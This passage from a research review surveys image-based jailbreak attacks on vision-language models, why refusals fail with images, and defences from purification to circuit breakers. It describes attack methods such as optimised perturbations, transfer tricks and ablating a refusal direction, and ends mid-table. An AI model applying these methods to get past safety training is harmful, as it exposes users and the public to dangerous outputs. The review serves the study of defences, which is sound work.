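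UltraBreak limits the representation account of Gupta and colleagues but doesn't refute it. The attack works without changing the target models' connectors, so mismatched connectors can't block every image jailbreak, though they may still block noise. Developers train each connector on ordinary pictures, many of which contain writing, so two connectors are more likely to produce similar representations of a letter than of a pattern unlike anything in their training data.

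If that is right, UltraBreak has moved some way towards a typographic attack, though it isn't clear how far. The evidence is how the images look, and Cui and colleagues did not report whether the models read the shapes as words. Asking the models to transcribe the shapes, or testing hand-drawn copies, would help to settle this.

*FORCE* (2025) attributes poor transfer to perturbations that rely on features in the surrogate's early layers and on image frequencies that carry little meaning. Its method searches for perturbations that still work when those features vary, and it weakens those frequencies.

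### Jailbreaks on commercial models

In UltraBreak's main test, compliance by the three commercial models rose from 26% to 39% for GPT-4.1 Nano, from 28% to 42% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% for Claude 3 Haiku. The percentages fit a test of about 50 requests per model, so each increase would be only five to seven extra answers. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests, for ethical reasons and to avoid being blocked. They give no figures for the reworded text alone on these models, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from the image.

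The attack barely worked on larger models. GPT-5 complied with 24% of the requests without an attack and 26% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 30% to 20%. The high compliance rates without an attack suggest that many of the requests were mild, since GPT-5 complied far less often in MMJailBench.

Cui and colleagues blame the difference in size between the surrogate and these models. In their tests on the Qwen family, images made on a larger surrogate transferred better, and larger targets were harder to attack. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had newer safety training, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of size.

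A later attack did better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, began with two images, x₁ and x₂, that both jailbreak an open model, Qwen3-VL 8B. Blending the two in varying proportions gave images that worked at only 12 of 21 points. They then searched for a third image, x_c, that bends the path between them:

φ(u) = (1 − u)² · x₁ + 2u(1 − u) · x_c + u² · x₂

As u goes from 0 to 1, φ(u) moves from one image to the other. After the search, all 21 points along the curve worked. Successful images are therefore not always isolated, though the existence of some path may be unsurprising with so many pixel values to adjust.

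To make the images work on another model, Zhang and colleagues trained two small classifiers on that model's responses to earlier jailbreak images. One predicts whether the model will answer, and the other whether the answer will be harmful. The search then favours images that both classifiers rate highly. The method requires the target's answers, though not its weights, so it isn't transfer in the strict sense.

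They compared the attack with FigStep on requests from MM-SafetyBench and AdvBench, using GPT-6 as the judge:

| Target | FigStep | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, all topics | 17.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6, illegal activity | 4.5% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6, financial advice | 27.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all topics | 19.7% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, illegal activity | 7.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, financial advice | 32.0% | 65.6% |

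These are the highest rates reported here for optimised images on recent commercial models, but they lack a no-attack baseline. FigStep can't serve as that baseline because it sometimes lowers compliance. On LLaVA-1.6, Cui and colleagues measured 47.9% with FigStep and 80.3% without any attack. The overall averages also include topics such as financial advice and political lobbying, where a model may reasonably answer. Cui and colleagues had dropped three topics of this kind from SafeBench because these could inflate an attack's measured success.

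Still, the three open models that Zhang and colleagues tested complied with only 5% to 6% of the plain requests. If GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro comply with such requests about as rarely, the attack accounts for most of the 41.9% and 47.1%.

The results on open models also suggest how much the classifiers contribute. With images made on Qwen3-VL, the full attack succeeded 70.0% of the time on InternVL3.5 and 78.6% on Gemma 3. Without the classifier that predicts whether the model will answer, the rates fell to 39.3% and 55.6%. FORCE, which uses no information from the targets, reached 66.1% and 74.6% in the same comparison, so strict transfer between open models of similar size no longer looks exceptional. For GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Zhang and colleagues report results only for the version that learns from the target's answers. To collect those answers, an attacker would have to send the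 company's model many jailbreak attempts.

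## 2024 to 2026: why refusals learned from text can fail when an image is present

Attacks have shown that an image can weaken a model's refusals, and researchers have proposed three explanations. Training on images may erode earlier safety training, image vectors may put the language model into states its safety training never covered, and successful attacks may suppress an internal signal for refusal. These explanations are compatible, and each has some evidence.

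Much of that evidence doesn't concern optimised noise. An attack image can affect a model simply by being an image, through the harmful content it shows, or through the perturbation. To isolate the effect of the perturbation, researchers have to compare the model's responses to the same picture before and after optimisation.

### Training on pictures weakens text refusals

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared open multimodal models with the language models they were built from. Both received the same typed requests without an image, so any difference had to come from the multimodal models' additional training. The table gives refusal rates before and after that training. XSTest contains both harmful questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

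| Language model → multimodal model | AdvBench, harmful | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA-1.5 7B | 96.7% → 93.6% | 90.5% → 73.5% | 26.0% → 8.8% |
| Vicuna 13B → LLaVA-1.5 13B | 99.6% → 97.9% | 94.5% → 90.0% | 24.8% → 14.8% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 100.0% → 81.0% | 97.0% → 83.5% | 31.6% → 11.2% |

The models refused both harmful and harmless questions less often, so the training seems to have made them more likely to answer in general. Harmful training data was part of the cause. Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data, and retraining the smaller LLaVA without them raised its refusal rate on harmful XSTest questions from 73.5% to 77.5%, still well below Vicuna's 90.5%.

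Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PolyJailbreak*, found a similar gap with their own 400 harmful requests. LLaVA-1.5 7B gave harmful answers to 45.0% and Vicuna to 36.5%. They also noted that some designs avoid the problem. The developers of Llama 3.2-Vision froze the language model and added separate attention layers for images. These layers contribute nothing when there is no image, so the model refuses text-only requests as it did before.

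But freezing the language model doesn't protect it from images. MiniGPT-4 contains an unmodified Vicuna, and the first perturbed images still bypassed its safety training. Eroded safety training may make an attack easier, but it can't fully explain why these attacks work.

Zong and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by building VLGuard, a set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 requests and model answers. Each harmful image comes with a refusal, and each harmless one comes with a request the model should answer and another it should refuse. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, which took less than an hour on two A100 processors. Refusals of harmful XSTest questions rose to 94.0%, and the success rate of FigStep, the typographic attack, fell from 90.4% to zero. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions also rose, from 8.8% to 19.2%, but the model still refused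 fewer of them than Vicuna did.

Text-only safety examples were much less effective. They restored the refusal rate on AdvBench to 100%, but FigStep still succeeded 87.0% of the time. A model can therefore reliably refuse typed requests and still comply when the same kind of request appears in an image.

### The same request with and without an image

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the models' internal states. They took harmful and harmless requests with images and made a second version of each, replacing the image with a caption so that both versions had roughly the same content. At every layer of LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4, they recorded the vector at the last input token and trained a linear classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

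In the middle layers, the classifier was correct about 90% of the time with captions and about 65% of the time with images. When trained on the captioned versions, a classifier labelled as safe about 70% of the harmful requests that included images.

To measure the shift, let s be the average vector for harmless captioned requests minus the average for harmful ones. Let m be the vector for one request with its image minus the vector for the same request with its caption. For requests that jailbroke the model, the average m and s had a cosine above 0.7, and for those that failed it was below 0.2. The researchers' correction, ShiftDC, removes the part of m that lies along s from the state x:

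x̂ = x − (m · s / ‖s‖²) · s

On LLaVA-1.5 7B, this cut FigStep's success from 62.4% to 8.5% and left scores on two tests of visual ability almost unchanged.

Zou and colleagues concluded that images make models perceive harmful requests as safe. The data also fit another explanation. A model's internal state at the last token partly reflects whether it is about to refuse, so harmful requests that succeed would produce states closer to those of harmless requests, whatever made them succeed. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later research that found language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

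*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) measured the shift at three layers in each of five models. Jailbreak pictures from benchmarks moved the internal state in much the same direction as ordinary pictures did, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in all 15 cases. At the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5 7B the similarity was 0.95, but the jailbreak pictures moved the state further. Much of the shift therefore comes from the presence of an image, whatever it contains.

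Subtracting the average shift for ordinary pictures at that layer raised refusals of jailbreak inputs from 15.9% to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same length had no effect. But these figures come from checking answers against a list of refusal phrases. When Yin and colleagues used a language model to classify the answers instead, 81% to 95% counted as refusals even without the subtraction, and the average gain over the 15 cases fell from 41 points to 8. The shift is real, but its effect on actual compliance may be much smaller than the phrase list suggests.

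### Some models refuse more with a blank image

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white picture to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, giving 22 settings. The picture made 10 settings stricter and 7 more permissive, with no clear change in the other 5. These results don't fit the idea that images simply make requests look safe, because then even a blank picture should have made every model more permissive.

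They summarised each model's behaviour as a threshold. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless ones, the threshold is

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A lower threshold means more refusals overall. Some of the refusal rates behind it were:

| Model | Harmful, text only → blank image | Harmless, text only → blank image |
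|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, VLGuard mixed into training | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, flagged examples removed | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% |
| MiMo-VL 7B, reasoning off | 93.9% → 69.6% | 43.6% → 20.2% |

Zong and colleagues' two versions of LLaVA have the same design, but adding the blank picture made one refuse more often and the other less often. Zhang and colleagues did not explain what determines the direction of the effect, but this pair suggests that training data matters. Every VLGuard example includes an image and most teach a refusal, so a model trained on them may learn to associate images in general with refusing.

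Ordinary photographs shifted the threshold about as much as the blank picture did. In 11 of the 15 settings that allowed a fair comparison, filler text of the same length didn't reproduce the shift.

The image seems to act late, on the decision to refuse. For most of the models, Zhang and colleagues placed the image after the request. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the image could not change the vectors for the request, but refusals still changed. When the researchers blocked all later tokens in MiMo-VL from using the image, refusals of harmful requests rose from 67.9% to 96.0%, compared with 93.9% without the image.

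### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had already found a way to control that decision in text-only models. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, and found the direction in three steps:

1. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its internal vectors at every layer, at the tokens of the chat format between the instruction and the answer.
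2. At each layer and position, they subtracted the average vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, which gave a set of candidate directions.
3. They tried the candidates on other instructions and kept the one, r, that controlled refusal best without otherwise changing the model's behaviour much.

Adding r to a model's internal vectors made it refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. To remove the direction, they subtracted from each vector x its component along r̂, which is r scaled to length 1:

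x′ = x − (r̂ · x) · r̂

For example, if r̂ is (1, 0), the vector (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). With this component removed at every layer, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, though steering a model along any of them had similar effects. *Minionese* also cites evidence that families of directions can control refusal.

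Arditi and colleagues tested whether an optimised text attack suppresses the refusal direction by appending one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. The cosine similarity between the model's final state and the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, whereas it stayed high with random suffixes of the same length. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix, which fits the later finding of Ben-Tov and colleagues that strong suffixes dominate the last tokens before the answer. The comparison with random suffixes isolates the effect of optimisation, but the test covered only one suffix on one small model.

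The image measurements cover only unoptimised pictures. Zhang and colleagues computed a similar refusal direction in five multimodal models. When they added a blank picture to harmless requests, the LLaVA trained without the flagged examples refused less often, and movement along this direction accounted for 81% of the drop. The LLaVA trained with VLGuard refused more often, and movement along the direction accounted for none of the rise.

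They also measured the average change that a blank picture makes to the final state of Qwen3-VL 8B, then added that change to the model's final state on 100 harmless requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65, compared with 81 when the picture was present. A random change of the same size had no clear effect. Yin and colleagues found that the shift caused by ordinary pictures partly overlaps with a refusal direction computed from text, with an average cosine similarity of 0.35.

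None of these image experiments used a perturbed image. An optimised image may well suppress refusal in the same way as the suffix did on Qwen, but that remains a hypothesis.

### What the perturbation adds

The evidence that isolates optimised image noise comes from models' answers. The studies by Qi and colleagues and by Bailey and colleagues both compared a picture with perturbed versions of it. Zong and colleagues repeated the attack of Qi and colleagues, with a budget of 16/255, on LLaVA-1.5 7B before and after the VLGuard repair. They measured the share of outputs with at least one toxic attribute:

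| Version of LLaVA-1.5 7B | Ordinary image | Optimised image | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 49.1% | 10.0 points |
| VLGuard mixed into training | 19.3% | 41.5% | 22.2 points |
| VLGuard training added afterwards | 15.2% | 37.9% | 22.7 points |

Under attack, the repaired models were about as toxic as the original model was when given an ordinary image. The attack undid most of the repair, so optimised images must exploit more than the loss of earlier safety training.

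In the blank-image experiment, the picture made the version with VLGuard mixed into its training stricter, but an optimised image more than doubled the same version's toxicity. Toxic text and compliance with harmful requests are different measures, but the contrast is a reason not to use blank images to explain adversarial ones.

### Larger and newer models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present the main opposing evidence in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They sent 472 harmful requests to ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The conditions included no image, a blank image, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture and a picture of written text. Five models, including Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, refused more than 90% of the requests in every condition. Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text.

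This design also isolates the effect of harmful content, because the request stays the same while the picture changes. Replacing a harmless photograph with a harmful picture cut Qwen2.5-VL 7B's refusal rate from 90.9% to 76.9% and GLM-4.1V 9B's from 77.3% to 67.8%. The other eight models' refusal rates changed by about 5 percentage points or less.

The two sets of results are largely compatible, although Zhang and colleagues called the conclusion about text incorrect. Li and colleagues had chosen requests that models consistently refuse as text, and a moderate shift in the refusal threshold hardly affects such requests. In Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking, a blank image moved the threshold 0.54 standard deviations towards compliance. On a normal curve, that shift lowers a refusal rate of 50.8% to about 30%, but lowers a rate of 97.5% only to about 92%. The measured rates were similar, at 27.8% for harmless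 requests and 93.4% for harmful ones. Images therefore affect refusals most when requests are borderline, although MiMo-VL is an exception because its refusal rate fell sharply on harmful requests.

Li and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that cause refusals, and found 48 to 130 per model for harmful text but at most 9 for harmful pictures. Suppressing the text neurons cut refusals of harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. It also cut refusals by 20 percentage points when the harm was only in the picture and the text was a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. So refusals of harmful pictures seem to depend partly on neurons that respond to harmful text. With the same neutral request, GLM-4.1V refused 10.4% of harmful pictures but 61.7% of pictures containing harmful words.

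Larger and newer models seem less sensitive to the mere presence of an image. Among the Qwen3-VL Instruct models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the threshold shift was 0.73 at 2 billion parameters and 0.09 at 32 billion, though it didn't fall steadily in between. The newer Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.8 27B showed no clear shift. Even so, with reasoning off, Qwen3.8's refusal rate on the harmless requests fell from 81.4% without an image to 71.1% with a blank one.

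Outsiders can study commercial models only through their answers. In MMJailBench, adding a blank picture barely changed average compliance, though individual models may have moved in opposite directions. Meaningful pictures can still get past refusals that work on text. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) encoded harmful requests in visual symbols. The attack succeeded on 40.9% of requests with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent code in text.

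## 2023 to 2026: defences and how well they hold

Defenders can clean the image before the encoder receives it, train the encoder to ignore small changes, alter the language model so that it can't continue a harmful answer, or inspect the answer before the user sees it. Most of these methods work well against the attacks their designers tried, but far fewer have been tested against an attacker who knew about them.

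### Cleaning the image

Diffusion purification, also called DiffPure, relies on a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a model has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The defender first mixes random noise η into the uploaded picture x:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · η

Adding noise to the image masks the perturbation along with the fine detail. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in detail typical of natural images, which shouldn't include the perturbation.

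Qi and colleagues tested this on their own attack images for MiniGPT-4, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 and three noise levels. The table gives each noise level as the weight √(1 − α_t) and shows the share of outputs in which Perspective API found a toxic attribute. With an ordinary picture, the share was 34.8%.

| Perturbed image | Not cleaned | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
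| ε = 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| ε = 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| ε = 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| Unbounded | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

The middle noise level brought every image to within 3 points of the baseline. Qi and colleagues concluded that all three levels work, but on the 16/255 image the other two removed less than a third of the extra toxicity. Oddly, the faintest perturbation was the hardest to clean, and heavy noise did worse on it than medium noise. The test used only one image per budget, so this may be chance. It also didn't measure the effect on ordinary use, where a diffusion model that redraws a photograph of a receipt may well change the numbers on it.

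For some attacks the diffusion model may be unnecessary. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* tested a defence that only adds random noise to each picture before LLaVA receives it. The attacks were meant to spoil captions and answers, not to jailbreak the model. They cut LLaVA's scores almost to zero, and the noise restored them to about the level of models with hardened encoders, with little loss on clean pictures. The defence still worked when the attack took into account noise of the same strength.

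Adding noise probably works because a perturbation, unlike the content of a photograph, depends on exact pixel values. The noise raised the average cosine similarity between the vectors of a perturbed picture and its clean original from 0.53 to 0.71. However, the researchers recommend noise only against attackers who lack full knowledge of the defence, warning that the benefit does not extend to those who have it.

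### Majority votes and certificates

A defender can also make several randomly altered copies of an input, run the model on each and go with the majority. SmoothLLM does this for text by changing random characters. Voting makes the more common outcome even more likely. If an attack fails on 70% of altered copies, a vote over 11 copies produces a refusal 92% of the time, but if it fails on only 40%, the vote produces a refusal just 25% of the time. Each answer also takes 11 runs of the model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) object to the extra computation that SmoothLLM and similar methods require in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*.

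Some methods come with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the decision. The simplest example is erase-and-check, a defence against suffixes. It deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a message and has a filter inspect each shortened version. If the attacker appended at most 20 tokens, one of the first 20 shortened versions is the bare request, so the defence catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the bare request. The proof doesn't show how good the filter is, and it doesn't cover longer suffixes or requests reworded throughout.

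For images, a common certificate concerns a filter with two verdicts, harmful and harmless. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the picture. If the filter gives the same verdict on a share p of them, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ · z(p)

can overturn the vote, where z again converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Take pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 99%. Then R is about 0.58. But moving every value of a 224 by 224 picture by a single step out of 255 already has an ℓ2 size of 1.52, and a change of 16 steps has a size of 24.3. On the same scale, even the smallest average change that Carlini and colleagues needed in 2023, 0.86 on LLaVA, lies outside the certificate.

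Random masking gives a different guarantee. Suppose a picture is divided into 256 patches, and the filter inspects many copies in which each patch has a 10% chance of being visible. If the attacker changes three patches, about 27% of the copies show at least one of them, so the attacker cannot overturn a verdict shared by 78% of the copies. That may protect against a small sticker, but gradient descent on a whole image changes all 256 patches, so practically every copy contains part of the perturbation.

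A certificate guarantees that a decision stays the same, which is useful only if the decision was right. The decision must also come from a short list, as Qi and colleagues pointed out, whereas a chat model can give endlessly many answers. A company can certify a yes-or-no filter, but it's much harder to define what it would mean to certify a conversation.

### Training the encoder on attacks

In adversarial training, a network learns from perturbed pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues were already training classifiers this way in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues later strengthened the method by making the pictures with projected gradient descent. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied it to the encoder that many multimodal models share. Their method, FARE, looks for an encoder φ that solves

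min over φ of Σᵢ max over ‖z − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖²

φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, xᵢ is a training photograph and z is a perturbed version of it. The inner maximum stands for the attacker: ten steps of projected gradient descent look for the z whose vector lies furthest from the original one. The outer minimum adjusts the encoder to bring that vector back. Since z may also be the unperturbed photograph, the encoder has to keep its old output on clean pictures, and a developer can swap it into a finished model without retraining anything else. The whole training took about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

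An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to give perturbed photographs the right label from a fixed list, which distorts its vectors for everything not on the list. Schlarmann and colleagues measured LLaVA-1.5 7B's captions with CIDEr, which scores their similarity to human captions. On clean pictures, the score was 115.5 with the original CLIP, 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, it was 3.1 with the original CLIP, 40.9 with FARE and 35.3 with TeCoA. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes a successor that uses text differently to guide the training and is meant to keep the encoder robust on kinds of picture it wasn't trained on.

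When used as a classifier without further training, FARE averaged 61.1% accuracy across 13 image datasets, down from CLIP's 73.1%. The loss varied widely between datasets. It was only about 3 points on common objects, but accuracy on satellite photographs fell from 62.6% to 18.3%.

Later researchers argued that a brief round of adversarial training can't achieve much if the encoder has to stay close to the original CLIP. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, took encoders that other groups had trained on attacks from the start, using web-scale data, and trained LLaVA around them. The follow-up from 2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describes an encoder of the same size as CLIP's that learned from images and captions while under attack. The scores below are averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests,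 with the strongest attack at 8/255:

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Pretrained on attacks | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Same, with the language side also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The newer encoder outperforms FARE in every column, so part of FARE's performance loss came from its method and isn't inherent to robustness. Still, the best defended model loses more than half of its caption score under attack.

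Defences against attacks can also make a model less robust to other changes in an image. When artificial fog in the pictures went from the mildest to the heaviest level, LLaVA's caption score on one test fell by 14% with the original CLIP, 84% with FARE and 61% with the newer encoder. Averages for clean photographs don't include this loss, which could matter for a driving assistant.

The success of adversarial training also depends on the encoder it starts from. When the same team tried it on a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP, the model's caption score on clean images dropped from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under attack fell to zero. Adding a robust encoder next to a weak one hardly helps, because the attacker needs only one weak path into the language model. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both a robust encoder and the original CLIP, its caption score on one test under attack at 4/255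 was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone.

Adversarial training now looks practical for models of this size, at least for tuning a finished model, although Qi and colleagues thought in 2023 that it would take too much compute. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) describes adversarial tuning of LLaVA with 100 malicious questions and 500 harmless examples, which took about four hours on a single A100.

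### When the attacker may use any picture

All these encoders were trained to resist small changes to an ordinary photograph, which suits them to defending against a third party who plants a picture that has to look innocent. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force LLaVA to output exact sentences, such as false financial advice, with changes of at most 4/255. They succeeded in all 150 attempts when LLaVA used the original CLIP encoder and in none when it used FARE.

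A jailbreaker doesn't have to keep changes to an image that small. A proof that no image within 4/255 of a holiday photograph breaks the model doesn't cover a picture of coloured noise, which is outside that range. Defences have no guarantee at larger perturbation budgets, so only experiments can show how well they work there.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran the 2023 attack of Qi and colleagues against LLaVA with each encoder and counted harmful answers to 40 requests:

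| Budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

FARE's protection extends well past its training budget of 4/255. Attacks of up to 32/255 barely raised the success rate above the baseline, but the defence failed at 64/255. The test used only forty requests, and Schlarmann and colleagues called it preliminary and said it might overestimate robustness.

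The 2026 study repeated the attack with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The number of toxic outputs was:

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Pretrained on attacks | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| Same, with the language side also trained on attacks | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At the largest budget, FARE appears to be worse than no defence, but the labels are in doubt. The counts for the first three encoders at 64/255 are identical to those that Malik and colleagues published in 2025 for 128/255, and for one of the three the earlier paper names a different encoder, so at least one of the papers must have mislabelled them. If the earlier labels are right, FARE still helped a good deal at 128/255. The study also has no row for an ordinary picture, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 200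 or so toxic outputs the attack caused. It is safer to conclude that the encoders pretrained on attacks do better, since they do so under either labelling.

Encoder training also seems to help against pictures with no optimised noise. Malik and colleagues tested HADES, an attack that combines written words with generated pictures. It succeeded 62.4% of the time with the original CLIP, 55.9% with FARE and 45.4% with the best of their encoders. Scores on clean questions about text in pictures fell in the same order, from 44.1% to 33.4% and 25.1%. The attack may therefore succeed less often because the models read text less well and miss some of the harmful instructions written in the pictures.

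### Disrupting harmful states inside the model

Refusal training, including training on visual safety data such as VLGuard, mostly teaches a model how to begin its answer, so an attack that makes the model begin a harmful answer often gets the rest as well. Zou, who had also led the work on GCG, developed circuit breaking with colleagues. This method trains models with the aim of making the internal states behind a harmful answer unusable.

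It needs two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, usually without the requests that led to them, because a model that sees the request would refuse and never enter the harmful state. The other contains ordinary conversations and some refusals. Let h be the original model's internal states and h′ those of the model in training. The loss is

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h(harmful), h′(harmful))) + c₂ · ‖h(ordinary) − h′(ordinary)‖₂

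The first term pushes the model's internal states for harmful text until they are perpendicular to what they were before training, and the second keeps the states for other text unchanged. All the weight is on the first term at the start of training, and the two weights are equal by the end. If a model trained this way starts on a harmful answer, its states soon stop carrying the information it needs to continue, and the text becomes incoherent. The method doesn't depend on how the attacker got the model to start, so in principle it works against both adversarial images and adversarial suffixes.

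Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers against image attacks on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, using 133 harmful requests. They optimised each image for 1,000 steps to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, changing each pixel by at most 32/255, and checked the answers by hand. Circuit breakers cut the compliance rate by 84% relative to the original model, and scores on two tests of visual ability stayed within 0.5% of the original's. A written instruction to avoid harmful answers barely helped against the images and lowered one of those scores by 3.3%.

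The models' usefulness to ordinary users fell more than the ability tests suggest. On people's real conversations with a chatbot, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for the text model Mistral 7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 8B.

Circuit breakers were also tested on text models against an attacker who could feed in any vectors in place of words. They cut the attack's success rate from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) questioned these results, since an attacker with unlimited freedom over continuous inputs should nearly always succeed. A few simple changes to the attack raised its success rate against circuit breakers to 100%.

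Zou and colleagues had described free choice of vectors as an unrealistically strong attack, which is fair for a chatbot that accepts only typed text. The attack is more realistic for a multimodal model, because every uploaded picture is turned into vectors that match no word. But a picture can produce only the vectors that the encoder and connector allow, so Schwinn's 100% is an upper limit for images, not an estimate. The 84% reduction comes from an image attack that used a standard target and was not adapted to the circuit breakers. An image designed to get past them would succeed at a rate somewhere between those two results, but neither paper measured it.

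### Detecting attacks and harmful answers

A detector screens messages or answers without changing the model. The oldest kind for text is the perplexity filter. It reduced GCG's success rate on LLaMA-2-Chat to zero but had no effect on AutoDAN's fluent prompts, so Zou and colleagues consider such filters effective only against attackers who don't adapt. Text filters also cannot check images.

One defence against adversarial images is to alter the input slightly and check whether the model's response stays the same. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends input checks of this kind, together with a review of the output. The noise experiments on LLaVA give a reason to expect such checks to work. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, added noise moved the vectors of perturbed images much further than those of clean ones. In the model trained on attacks, the two moved about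 equally, so a detector that relies on this signal would have little difference to detect in a model with a hardened encoder. It would probably also struggle with images like UltraBreak's, which were selected for effects that survive shifting and rotation.

Zou and colleagues tried a detector inside the model. They trained a small classifier on internal states and stopped the answer as soon as any token looked harmful:

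| Defence | Mistral 7B, average ASR | Llama 3 8B, average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear classifier | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The averages cover plain requests and four text attacks. The small network nearly matched circuit breakers at about the same rate of needless refusals, and it needs no change to the language model. Its test was easier, however, because none of the attackers knew about it.

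A check on the finished answer can catch an attack whether it came from an image, a suffix or a clever story. Its weakness is accuracy. Qi and colleagues found that the available filtering services disagreed with one another, and warned that false alarms would make models less helpful. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly stops 1% of ordinary answers. Among a million messages, it would stop 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless answers. Attackers can also keep trying, and each new attempt is another chance to get past the filter.

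### Attacks that expect the defence

The success rates in these tests are minimums, because each experiment uses only a few attacks and a better one could raise the rate. A low rate may only mean that the attack was weak, as with the image-classifier defences that Zimmermann and colleagues checked.

Testing a defence only against the attack it was designed to stop can make it look much stronger than it is. Zou and colleagues compared an ordinary Mistral 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to resist GCG. GCG succeeded 88.7% of the time on the ordinary model and 7.8% on the trained one. An attack that used a language model to devise jailbreaks succeeded 85.8% and 68.7% of the time, respectively.

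The effort behind an attack matters too. When Schlarmann and colleagues forced exact sentences out of the undefended LLaVA, they needed 10,000 steps, and with 500 the attack did much worse. The following pairs compare a first evaluation with a stronger one of the same defence:

| Defence | Measure | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, Llama 3 8B | ASR | 9.6% | 100% |
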